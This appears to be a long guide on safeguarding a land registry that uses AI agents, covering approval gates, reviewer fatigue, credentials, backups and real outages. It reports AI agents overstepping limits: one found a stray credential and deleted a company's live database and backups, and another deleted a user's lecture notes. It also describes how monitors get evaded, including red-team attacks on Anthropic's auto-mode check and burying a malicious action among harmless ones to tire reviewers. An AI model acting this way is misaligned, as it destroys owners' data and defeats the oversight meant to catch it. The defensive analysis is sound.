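A registry could adopt YoloFS's rule that the agent never commits its own work, and handle messages as KAIROS does. The database would hold the letter confirming a discharge until the discharge took effect, and delete the letter if staff cancelled the discharge. But a letter warning the lender about the pending discharge would have to go out immediately.

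Few products are likely to offer all of this. Of the 435 works on persistent agents that Ding and colleagues surveyed, only 27 provide any form of rollback. Even that count overstates how many would help a registry, because it includes systems that restore an agent's own stored facts or reverse a half-finished task. Systems that undo effects elsewhere, which a registry needs most, are the rarest of the three kinds.

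*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside systems should accept a task's transaction number, pass it to every other system they call and reverse all the linked effects on request. Staff could then find and cancel every entry, refund and unsent letter linked to application A900. Most existing systems offer at best a fixed number and a way to compensate for an action, so for now a registry would have to keep its own list of linked effects.

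### The right to erasure

Keeping every version seems to conflict with data-protection law. An append-only register never erases anything, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have personal data erased when an organisation no longer needs it.

The right to erasure has an exception for data that an organisation must process to comply with a legal obligation. IAPP's *Manni does the right to be forgotten apply to company registers* explains that a person can't demand erasure of data that the law requires a register to keep, unless that law sets a time limit. UK law has a similar exception. A registry should therefore identify the law that requires it to keep old entries, rather than assume that every record it holds is exempt.

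The leading case concerned an Italian company director, Salvatore Manni. He believed that properties in a tourist complex weren't selling because the companies register linked him to an earlier company that went bankrupt in 1992. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-398/15* (2017) that EU countries could not guarantee people a right to have such data erased after a certain time. The court saw no single date after which nobody would need the entry, because legal claims can arise long after a company closes and the time limits for them vary between countries.

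The court allowed countries, in exceptional cases and after a sufficiently long time, to limit access to the data to people who can show a specific interest in it. Manni's unsold properties weren't enough reason on their own, because buyers had a legitimate interest in knowing his history.

Germany has since applied a similar restriction to its register of associations. According to DataGuidance, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the registry must remove an entry about a former board member from the public internet register after 20 years. The registry may then show it only to someone with a legitimate interest. This approach suits a land register well because the old rows stay in place, so staff can still trace and reverse a mistake, but the public can't read them online.

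The exception is weaker for data that nobody had to file. *Agentsia po vpisvaniyata* (2024), another judgment of the EU court, concerned a company document published in Bulgaria's commercial register with personal details that the law did not require. According to DataGuidance, the judgment allows deletion, or publication in redacted form, in case of doubt. Heise online's *Commercial Register* reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice has also held that managing directors and partners can have such data deleted from the commercial register.

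A land registry also collects data it doesn't need. The letter about a repaid loan might include a phone number or details of the borrower's illness. The registry can keep such documents outside the append-only history and store only a reference to them in the row. If it later has to erase a phone number, it can replace the scan with a redacted copy without changing rows 1 to 3.

Restoring a snapshot taken before an erasure would bring back the erased data, such as a phone number. Editing every snapshot is slow and risky, so a registry could keep a list of erased items, identified only by their reference numbers, and erase those items again after each restore.

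## Setting approval gates

An approval gate holds an agent's change until a person or a separate program accepts it. Holding changes in staging helps only if whoever accepts them can recognise the wrong ones. Official advice favours approval by a person. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national agencies, calls for human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, and gives "deletion of critical records" as an example.

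The evidence on how well reviewers do this job is discouraging. It shows what tends to make them better or worse, but nearly all of it comes from software work and simulations, so it can't show how often a registry's staff would miss a wrong entry.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked its user before running a command that could do damage. In its newer "auto mode", a second model checks each such command and blocks it if it looks destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the two approaches.

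Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

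The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked six that the check allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
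| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could have stopped a command, the two together would have blocked 943, six more than the check alone. People blocked about 15% of the commands that the check also blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed, where human review was most needed.

People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The check blocked them at the same rate throughout.

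Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not registry officers working on their own records, and they had little to lose if a command ran. An officer deciding who owns a real house would probably look harder. But the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a wrong mortgage discharge looks much like a correct one. An officer who did three times as well as the testers would still miss more than half of the errors.

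Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live production systems, and a land register is such a system.

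### Where the automated check fails

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports worse figures for an earlier version of the check. The check has a quick first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first one blocked.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
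| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees. The second comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted, so its percentages are rough.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's consent as covering the action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to a deletion. In a registry, a program could easily make the same mistake by treating a lender's letter consenting to the discharge of one mortgage as consent to discharge another.

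The check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations because an agent could write a persuasive justification for a bad action. A registry should also remove them from what its officers see, or at least not put them at the top of the screen.

### How approval becomes a habit

Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run single actions, but they reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. This suggests that people consider plans but approve single commands with little thought. It doesn't prove that they find more errors in plans, since most single commands are harmless and someone may reject a sound plan because they want something else.

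Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests closely after approving many of them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in public software projects, using 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. The reviews spanned about seven months and came from 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such changes. Between the first tenth of a person's reviews and the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

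The changes did not become smaller over time, and the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything, since approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. The agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable, but the researchers had no direct measure of its quality. They suggest rotating reviewers and having someone re-examine long runs of approvals by one person.

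People's accounts of how they review permission requests are more reassuring than their behaviour. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider powers. A registry can use this tendency by sending its officers approval requests only for changes that matter.

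### Rules that people write in advance

Letting people set standing rules can reduce the number of requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading bank transactions.

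People in the first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model had decided in advance which actions needed approval. People in the third group wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
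| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least, 97 of 245 overreaching actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put off the decision, and then approved most of the requests. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people had approved 133, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

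For private data, a "never" rule would have blocked two overreaching actions and nothing useful, but only ten of the 35 people chose it. The others may have been reluctant to rule out something they might need later. The 35 felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

The second group's result provides little evidence about automated blocking, because the model correctly referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, and a participant had approved every one that went ahead. The experiment was also a short simulation with no real consequences. Yan added some participants to the third group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

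A registry can set firmer rules than these users did because it knows its work in advance. If an agent never needs to erase a closed title, the registry loses nothing by setting that action to "never", while setting it to "ask" leaves a chance that a tired officer will approve it.

### How many requests a reviewer can handle

Sending more cases to a person could even make a system less safe, if each extra case makes the person less attentive to the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked out when this would happen, using a set of 125 actions by coding agents and a simulated reviewer. A model scored the risk of the less obvious actions, and those above a chosen score went to the reviewer. The reviewer's reliability was:

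reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

The reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews exceeds the reviewer's capacity. Reliability then falls, but never below 20%. With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything goes to review |
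|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result follows directly from the assumption that the reviewer tires, and the study did not measure fatigue in real people. A reviewer who never tired would do best by reviewing every action. The percentages are also high because Turan chose difficult actions that the scoring model sorted badly. The lesson for a registry is that routine cases take up attention that reviewers need for dangerous ones, which fits the decline Anthropic measured in long sessions.

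Someone could exploit this. In the simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When 88% of routine actions went to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. When only 26% did, the attack failed until the attacker sent about 100 harmless actions. A fraudster might try this on a registry by submitting dozens of trivial applications before a false transfer. Limiting the number of cases each officer sees and shuffling the queue would make this harder.

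### Which changes should wait for approval

A registry can use the four reversibility classes, which range from changes that affect nobody to irreversible ones, to decide how much attention its officers should give each change.

| Class | Approval in the example register |
|---|---|
| 1. Draft entries | None |
| 2. Address changes | The owner confirms the new address, and staff review a sample |
| 3. Transfers and title closures | An officer approves each one |
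| 3. Mortgage discharges | The lender confirms, or automatic checks and a random sample apply |
| 4. Erasing the only copy of a record | The agent cannot do it, and two officers must approve it for staff |

The people with the most to lose from a mistake are often the best approvers, so confirmation from the lender's own system is a stronger safeguard than an officer's approval.

Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel before the action goes ahead. This could suit a change in class 2. A transfer, however, should stay in staging if no officer has decided by the end of the day, because otherwise transfers would go through without a decision whenever there was a backlog.

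### What the approver should see

An approval request often contains too little information for anyone to judge it. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but would run whatever code the file contains.

Even a complete description of one action may not be enough for a user to judge it. Suppose a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user has no reason to suspect a problem without seeing where the file came from.

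Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four ways of presenting approval requests. They recruited 80 volunteers, 20 for each version, and gave each person six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
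| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last version stated the combined effect of the agent's steps in one place and linked it to the supporting records. It did better than the plain log, but with so few participants the difference could be chance. Showing more facts had a larger benefit, and the evidence for it is stronger. Even so, people using the best version approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Officers in a registry, where errors are rare, might be less alert.

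In the invented case of the mistaken discharge, a good approval screen would show the entry as it was before the change and as it would be after, next to the evidence. The loan numbers are also invented.

| Item | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Entry now | Register | Mortgage M55, £180,000, active, securing loan 4408 |
| Entry after approval | Proposal in staging | Mortgage M55, discharged |
| Evidence of repayment | Lender's letter | "Loan 7731 has been repaid in full" |
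| Amount still owed | Lender's system | Loan 4408, £180,000 |

An officer who saw only "Discharge M55 under application A900?" would have no reason to refuse. This table makes the mismatch between the loan numbers easy to see. An ordinary program should fill in the table from the original records, because the agent that misread the letter would probably also summarise it wrongly. If both loan numbers are available as data, the program can reject the discharge without involving the officer.

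The officer should also review the whole case at once. In a house sale, the discharge of the old mortgage, the transfer and the new mortgage would each look reasonable as separate requests. With all three on one screen, the officer could see that the new lender's security depends on the discharge, and would make one decision instead of three. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing related actions together for a similar reason.

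### Who should approve

The approver should not gain when cases go through quickly. A team leader with a target for turnaround times has a reason to approve a doubtful transfer at the end of the month, and so does an officer whose manager counts cases per hour. Mitchell and colleagues propose separating these roles and dropping targets that reward volume. This matters especially for a registry that measures success by the share of applications it completes automatically, because each refusal at a gate lowers that share.

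Class 4 needs two approvers, as in the dual control banks use for payments. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the best screen missed 24% of unsafe requests. Two officers with that miss rate would both miss about 6% of unsafe requests, but only if they judged independently. The software should therefore give the second officer the original documents and hide the first officer's decision until the second has decided.

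After the agent's trial ends, officers should still decide some cases before they see what it proposes, as Mitchell and colleagues also recommend. In the example register, the random sample of discharges would suit this, and deciding those cases would keep officers in practice at work they would otherwise rarely do.

### Measuring attention with planted errors

If the agent is usually right, an officer who approves everything can be right nearly as often as one who checks everything carefully. For example, if one discharge in 1,000 is wrong, an officer who approves all of them will be right 99.9% of the time.

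To tell the two apart, a registry can plant known errors among the real cases and count how many each officer catches. Suppose the example register's officers review 240 real cases a day and staff add 12 planted ones, such as a discharge supported by a letter about a different loan. At four minutes each, the planted cases would add 48 minutes of review a day. Over 20 working days, the officers would see 240 planted errors. If they caught 192, their catch rate would be 80%, give or take about five percentage points.

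Results for individuals would be much less certain. If six officers shared the work, each would have seen only 40 planted errors, and the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. A manager shouldn't discipline someone over a month's results. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that a registry could misuse the data to judge performance. They suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or more training.

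The planted errors must resemble the mistakes an agent makes. If they are all obvious, the catch rate will be misleadingly high. They must also be harmless, so each one needs a hidden marker that makes the database reject the entry even if the officer approves it.

### Staffing the gates

The example register handles 1,000 discharges, transfers and title closures a day. Reviewing all of them at four minutes each takes about 67 hours. Reviewing every transfer and closure but only 5% of the 800 discharges means 240 cases, which take 16 hours.

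The cheaper plan leaves 760 discharges a day that no officer sees. If one in 1,000 is wrong, that amounts to 190 wrong discharges in a year of 250 working days, affecting mortgages worth £34.2 million. The random sample would rarely include one of them. It is better at finding widespread faults:

- If 10% of the discharges were wrong, a sample of 40 would include at least one wrong discharge on 98 or 99 days out of 100.
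- If 1% were wrong, it would include one on about a third of days.
- If one in 1,000 were wrong, it would include one on about one day in 25.

A fault that affects only a small lender could also go undetected for a while. If the agent got all eight of that lender's daily discharges wrong, the sample would have about a 34% chance of including one of them on any given day. The registry could fix this by reviewing at least one discharge per lender each day.

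A third plan adds automatic checks to the less time-consuming plan and sends any discharge they flag to an officer. Suppose the checks flag 90% of wrong discharges and, like the first stage of Anthropic's check, 8.5% of correct ones. They would flag about 68 discharges a day, and reviewing those not already in the sample would add a little over four hours of work.

How many errors each plan lets through also depends on how many the officers catch. The table uses two catch rates: 75.8%, from the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues, and 13.6%, from Anthropic's testers. Both come from other kinds of work, so they only illustrate the range.

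| | Review everything | Transfers, closures and 5% of discharges | The same, plus flagged discharges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time per day | 67 h | 16 h | About 20 h |
| Officers needed at 40 cases each | 25 | 6 | 8 |
| Wrong discharges let through per year at a 75.8% catch rate | 48 | 192 | 63 |
| Wrong discharges let through per year at a 13.6% catch rate | 173 | 199 | 175 |

If officers are attentive, the third plan does nearly as well as reviewing everything and takes less than a third of the time. If they aren't, even 67 hours of review a day achieves very little, so a registry should measure its officers' catch rate before hiring more of them.

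The limit of 40 cases a day for each officer is below the 50 requests after which Anthropic's testers did worst. Reviewing 40 cases takes about two hours and 40 minutes, with other work in between. The right limit for land registration may be different, and planted errors would show whether officers do worse late in their sessions.

Under all three plans, officers review every transfer. If one in 1,000 transfers is wrong, officers with the higher catch rate would still approve 11 or 12 of the roughly 48 wrong ones each year. None of the plans requires officers to review the 3,000 daily address changes, which rely on the owner's confirmation.

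The 16-hour plan would be reasonable if discharges wait long enough for lenders to check a daily list, because lenders should then catch most of the errors that officers never see. If discharges take effect at once, the plan carries far too much risk of uncaught errors, and the registry should use at least the third plan.

### Whether automated checks should replace people

The case for replacing human reviewers with an automated check is strong where they approve one action after another. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as human reviewers did and wasn't subject to fatigue, and adding a human reviewer barely improved its results. A human reviewer can also do harm by leading everyone else to believe that the actions are being properly checked.

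Better screens would narrow the gap, but they would not make up for reviewers' shifts being too long. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that better screens would close the gap. They argue that explanations can be wrong and can make a reviewer more inclined to agree.

Nobody has tested an automated check on well-formed false entries in a land register. Anthropic's check looks for actions that are dangerous or that the user did not authorise, but a false discharge is an authorised action based on the wrong facts. If the checking model is similar to the agent, it may also misread the same letter, because models tend to share errors. An attacker who finds one kind of application that a program accepts can submit it repeatedly. In a two-week test with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacks designed to get past Anthropic's check initially succeeded 12% of the time, and 7% after Anthropic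 strengthened it.

Legal limits on delegation and automated decisions are another reason to have people make some decisions. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government agencies to make human intervention possible for irreversible or high-risk actions and to document who is accountable for autonomous decisions. An officer who has read the evidence can also explain a transfer to the owner who lost the house and answer questions about it in court.

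This argument works only if the officer actually made the decision. Otherwise, naming the officer on the record mainly gives the registry someone to blame. Accountability also doesn't require an officer at every gate, because a named official can answer for the automatic checks on routine discharges and for the results of the planted errors.

The example registry should therefore let programs check every case and keep officers for transfers, closures and whatever the programs flag. It should test this division by giving the programs and the officers the same planted errors. If the officers add as little as Anthropic's testers did, the registry could make better use of the 13 hours a day it spends reviewing transfers and closures, for example by phoning owners to confirm that they are selling.

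## Keeping credentials, backups and the master copy out of the agent's reach

An approval gate can only stop commands that pass through it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found a credential in an unrelated file and used it to make a single request that removed both the live data and the customer's backups. A registry can prepare for this by controlling who holds the master copy, its backups and the credentials that can change them.

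The agent must not hold, or be able to find or request, any credential that would let it destroy both an entry and the means of restoring it. If the registry encrypts its backups, those means include the decryption key. Losing the key is as bad as losing the backup files, because no one can read them without it.

An agent that meets this rule can still record a false discharge. But it can't remove the evidence of what the register contained before.

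### Testing the rule

Staff can test the rule by working out which credentials the agent could reach:

1. List the credentials that the agent's tools use.
2. Add every credential in a place the agent can read, such as a settings file or an old script.
3. Add every credential that another program would give the agent on request.
4. Add every credential that someone could reset, or give wider rights, by using one already on the list.
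5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list stops growing, then write down everything these credentials can delete or overwrite between them.

The registry should apply the rule to the whole list of credentials, which is why the words "between them" matter. If one credential can delete only live entries and another only backups, each passes the rule by itself, but an agent that reached both could destroy everything.

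For the example register, an inventory might begin like this.

| Credential | Where it is | What it can destroy | Who can change its rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge credential | With the agent | Nothing, because it only adds entries | Access administrator |
| Database administrator's password | In an old maintenance script on the agent's server | Live entries and snapshots | Database administrator |
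| Backup program's login | On the backup server | Nothing, because it only reads the register and adds copies | Backup administrator |
| Backup administrator's login | On that person's own device | Any backup without a lock | Two senior officers |
| Account owner's login at the hosting company | In a safe | Everything in the account | The account owner |

The credential that the registry gave the agent is harmless, but the register fails the test because the agent can read the maintenance script, which contains a password. Staff should remove the password from the script and change the password, since other copies of the script may exist.

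The last column covers the less obvious danger that the agent could use the access administrator's login to give its own discharge credential the right to delete.

An inventory lists only what staff know about. In a presentation on ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment), Milan Pikula of Slovakia's National Security Authority says the attackers are determined groups who know more about the victim's backups than the victim does. A registry should therefore log in with each credential on a test copy of its systems and try to delete an entry and its backup.

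### The attack on Slovakia's land registry

Slovakia's land registry, the Geodesy, Cartography and Cadastre Office, suffered such an attack in January 2025. There is no sign that an AI agent was involved, but the case is still useful because these safeguards have to withstand a stolen administrator's login much as they have to withstand an agent that has found one.

An IT provider noticed the attack on Slovakia's land registry at 8.50 a.m. on Sunday 5 January, and the registry was then cut off from outside networks, according to *Celler*, a report by the Slovak news agency TASR. The interior ministry first described the problem as a minor outage. It confirmed a large-scale attack only on the evening of 8 January, according to TASR's *Interior Ministry* (2025). The agriculture minister later called it the biggest cyberattack in the country's history, according to The Record's *Slovakia’s land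 registry hit by biggest cyberattack in country’s history, minister says*. The attack came a month after one on Ukraine's state registers.

Early reports about the backups conflicted. Two articles relied on the Slovak technology site Živé.sk, so they count as one report. Property Forum's *Slovak real estate cadastre malfunctions after cyber attack* (2025) repeated the site's claim that the registry had no comprehensive backups. CIJ Europe's *Hackers target Slovak Land Registry in major cyberattack, data recovery uncertain* cited it for the claim that the registry had not made regular automated backups and might have lost some data permanently.

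Officials were more reassuring. On 9 January, a member of the incident response team said that the registry could restore critical services from secondary backups once specialists had checked them. The next day, ministers said that no data had been lost, and an official called the data "clean and uncompromised" (Uias, 2025, *News digest*).

On 14 January, opposition MPs who had met the heads of the registry and the National Security Authority gave a more precise account. In TASR's *Opposition*, one MP said that the registry had four backups and that the attackers had compromised one. The attackers wanted €12 million, which the state did not pay. Another MP said the latest backups dated from Friday 3 January, so they might not be complete.

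This account is second-hand, but it is the most specific one available. If it is right, the registry had separated its copies well enough to keep three of the four. How the attackers reached the fourth is not public. Slovensko.Digital, a non-profit group that monitors state IT projects, wrote in its annual report for 2025 that the public still had no complete picture of the causes.

Comparing the four backups would show if the attackers had altered only one of them. But if they had changed an entry in the live register before the registry made its copies, every copy would contain the same false entry. The MP who described the backups was therefore a little optimistic in thinking that comparing them would guarantee working data.

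### Why recovery took weeks

Restoring the register took months, even with the surviving backups. Local offices began to reopen on 13 January, and TASR's *Land Registry Departments in other Districts to Resume Work as of Thursday* (2025) lists more reopening from 23 January. The public could not look up current ownership records online again until 28 February, 54 days after the attack. Even then, the service ran on a substitute website with daily updates, and the online forms for registration applications still didn't work, according to TASR's *Land-registry Services with Updated Data to Be Restored on Friday*. In TASR's *Sutaj Estok*, an opposition MP calls this a temporary solution. Slovensko.Digital reports that some functions were still returning months after the attack.

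By late February the registry had all its data but lacked machines to run it on. Its new head, Lucia Gocnikova, said that staff had isolated every compromised server and computer. She did not expect the government's cyber-security unit to let staff reuse those systems' backups, because they might contain malware. A registry can reduce this delay by also saving its entries as plain data in a documented format, which staff can load onto clean machines without the old software.

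The outage did damage even though the state says nobody lost an entry. Bank customers with approved mortgages couldn't draw the money because they needed documents from the register. Contract deadlines did not move automatically, according to *Ransomware attack on Slovakia’s Real Estate Register causes nationwide outage* (2025), a note by the law firm Kinstellar. The firm thought there was little room for fraud while the register was closed, because in Slovakia a right in land takes effect only on registration. It advised owners to collect their own contracts and old title deeds during the outage and to check their entries once the register reopened.

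State auditors reported major deficiencies at the registry in 2019 and referred them to law enforcement. The Supreme Audit Office's *Land registry deposits delayed* (2025), published two months after the attack, found that staff needed 12 outdated, unconnected systems and applications to process one electronic application. The audit covered 2021 to 2023, so it can't explain the attack, but each of the 12 systems may have its own logins to list and protect.

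In a report released in July 2026, the National Security Authority counted the attack among the most significant of 2025. TASR's *NBU* adds that several other state institutions tested their systems in response.

Galjuš reports in *After Hacker Attack, Land Registry to Be Protected by Same Company* that the registry kept its existing contractor and placed an €8 million order with it without a public tender. The head of the registry's IT department expected a new system to take at least two years. Staying with a contractor that knows the system can be sensible, but any registry that hires one company for both the live register and the backups should check whether a single login at that company reaches both.

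### The fire in Daejeon

Copies can also disappear without anyone using a credential. On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery exploded during replacement work at South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon. The fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*.

Of the 96 systems, 95 had backups. The exception was G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of officials' work documents. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that about 191,000 officials in 74 agencies lost the files they had saved there.

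A ministry source said that G-Drive was too large to back up. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, the first copy would take about eight days, and later copies would need only the changes. Storing it would cost about $4,300 a month, at an assumed price of $5 per terabyte a month. Officials also described G-Drive as slow storage, so copying might have taken much longer, but the decision not to back it up still seems to reflect priorities, not just technical limits.

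Land registries often keep scanned deeds and letters in a store similar to G-Drive, which was not itself a register. A registry may need those documents to prove which version of an entry is right.

Systems with backups also took time to restore. By the morning of 2 October, only 110 of the 647 systems were running again, according to The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*. A year later, South Korea's state auditors blamed illegal electrical work by an unregistered company, a poor first response and weak arrangements for backup and recovery, according to 김 (2026) in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*.

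The government now wants its most important systems to recover from a disaster within an hour (최, 2026, *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*). The resident registration system is among those that will get dual operation (한, 2026, *재난에도 행정서비스 '무중단'…행안부, 공공 DR 구축 시동*). This is expensive, and a further tender for design work alone was worth 11 billion won (한, 2026, *공공시스템 재해복구 설계 확대…정부, 110억원 사업 추가 발주*).

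Dual operation lets a second site take over after a fire, but it gives little protection against a mistaken agent. A wrong deletion at one site soon reaches the other, as it does with mirrored disks. A registry therefore also needs older copies, stored where the live system can't change them.

### Choosing who holds what

Six custody choices cover most of these dangers.

| Choice | Protects against | Main cost |
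|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credential for each task | Use of a credential left over from other work | The agent stops if the program that issues credentials fails |
| Backups under a separate account and administrator | A login that controls the live register | A second administrator and a slower recovery |
| Retention lock | A mistaken or dishonest administrator | Staff can't erase data that the registry should not have kept |
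| Offline copy | Any command that arrives over a network | Manual work, and a copy that is days old |
| Copy at another institution or abroad | Loss of the building, the registry's systems or the country's data centres | Legal agreements and one more place from which data can leak |
| Deletion key split between officers | One careless, dishonest or deceived officer | Delay when officers are away |

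When the agent opens an application, a separate program issues a short-lived credential, which expires after, say, five minutes. If the agent leaves it in a file, whoever finds it the next day can't use it. Expiry alone is too weak, however, because an agent that makes an entry every three seconds could make 100 in five minutes. The credential should therefore also name the application it is for and work only for that one. The issuing program should follow fixed rules and be unable to issue a credential that allows deletion, since the agent can ask it for anything.

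It is safer for the backup system to fetch copies from the live register with a read-only login than for the register to send them. To send copies, the register's server needs a credential for the backup storage, and an agent that finds this credential may be able to overwrite the backups. The two systems also need separate sign-in services, because anyone who controls a shared one can enter both. The law professor whose lecture notes Claude deleted got them back because Claude couldn't reach the earlier versions stored at Dropbox.

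More frequent backups reduce the number of entries a registry can lose. With one backup a day, the example register could lose up to 4,000 entries. If the backup system fetched new entries every five minutes, the register could lose at most 100, even with the agent working at full speed.

### Locks that an administrator cannot shorten

A retention lock prevents anyone from deleting or changing a copy before a set date. Some locks exempt administrators with a special permission, so they don't protect against someone who steals the login of such an administrator. Under a stricter lock, an administrator can extend the period but never shorten it. Amazon's S3 storage service offers both kinds. Even under the strict kind, closing the account deletes the data, so the account owner's login belongs in the inventory. On equipment that the registry owns, the lock may depend on the machine's clock,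 and someone who can set the clock forward might end it early.

The lock on each backup has to last longer than mistakes usually take to find. If it lasts 90 days and an agent overwrites an owner's name in a register that doesn't keep old versions, then after 91 days every backup still locked will contain the wrong name. An append-only register avoids this because each new backup includes the old row.

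Locking copies of the entries is cheap. The example register adds about two gigabytes a year, so 50 years of entries would take up 100 gigabytes, and 90 daily copies would take up nine terabytes. At the same assumed price of $5 per terabyte, those copies would cost $45 a month. Scanned deeds need far more space and often contain personal data that the registry may have to erase, so they should have a separate store with a shorter lock.

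### Copies offline and abroad

An offline copy is a disk or tape that staff disconnect after writing to it, so no agent can delete it by sending a command. Staff have to reconnect it to update it, so they should alternate between two disks and never connect both at once. If they update a disk once a week, it could be missing up to 20,000 of the example register's entries, which they would have to restore from more recent backups. The disks also have to be in another building, or a fire could destroy them along with the servers.

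Estonia keeps copies of important state databases, including its land and population registers, in a server room in Luxembourg that it calls a data embassy. The two countries agreed on this in 2017. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the room without Estonia's consent, much as they may not enter a foreign embassy. If Estonia lost its data centres at home, for instance in an invasion, it would still have its records of property ownership.

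Estonia controls the servers in Luxembourg that hold its backup copies, so a person or agent with the right Estonian login could delete those copies despite the distance. A copy at a nearby national archive could be safer from a mistaken agent than one abroad, provided that the archive has its own administrator and the registry can't delete anything there, but it would be much less safe in a war. A registry that can afford only one outside copy should decide whether it fears a mistaken agent or a war more.

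### Splitting the deletion key

The registry will occasionally need to delete a backup, for example when a lock has expired and the law requires erasure. It can split the deletion key among officers using secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 7. A program picks a line that starts at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives three officers one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two officers can draw the line through their points and find the key, which is the value of *y* where *x* is zero. One officer alone can't, because many lines pass through any one point, each with a different starting value. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which an officer with one point learns nothing about the key.

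To calculate the benefit, assume that thefts are independent and that each officer has a 5% chance of having their part stolen in a year.

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets the whole key in a year |
|---|---|
| One officer holds the key | 5% |
| Three officers each hold a full copy | 14% |
| Any two of three officers must combine their parts | 0.7% |

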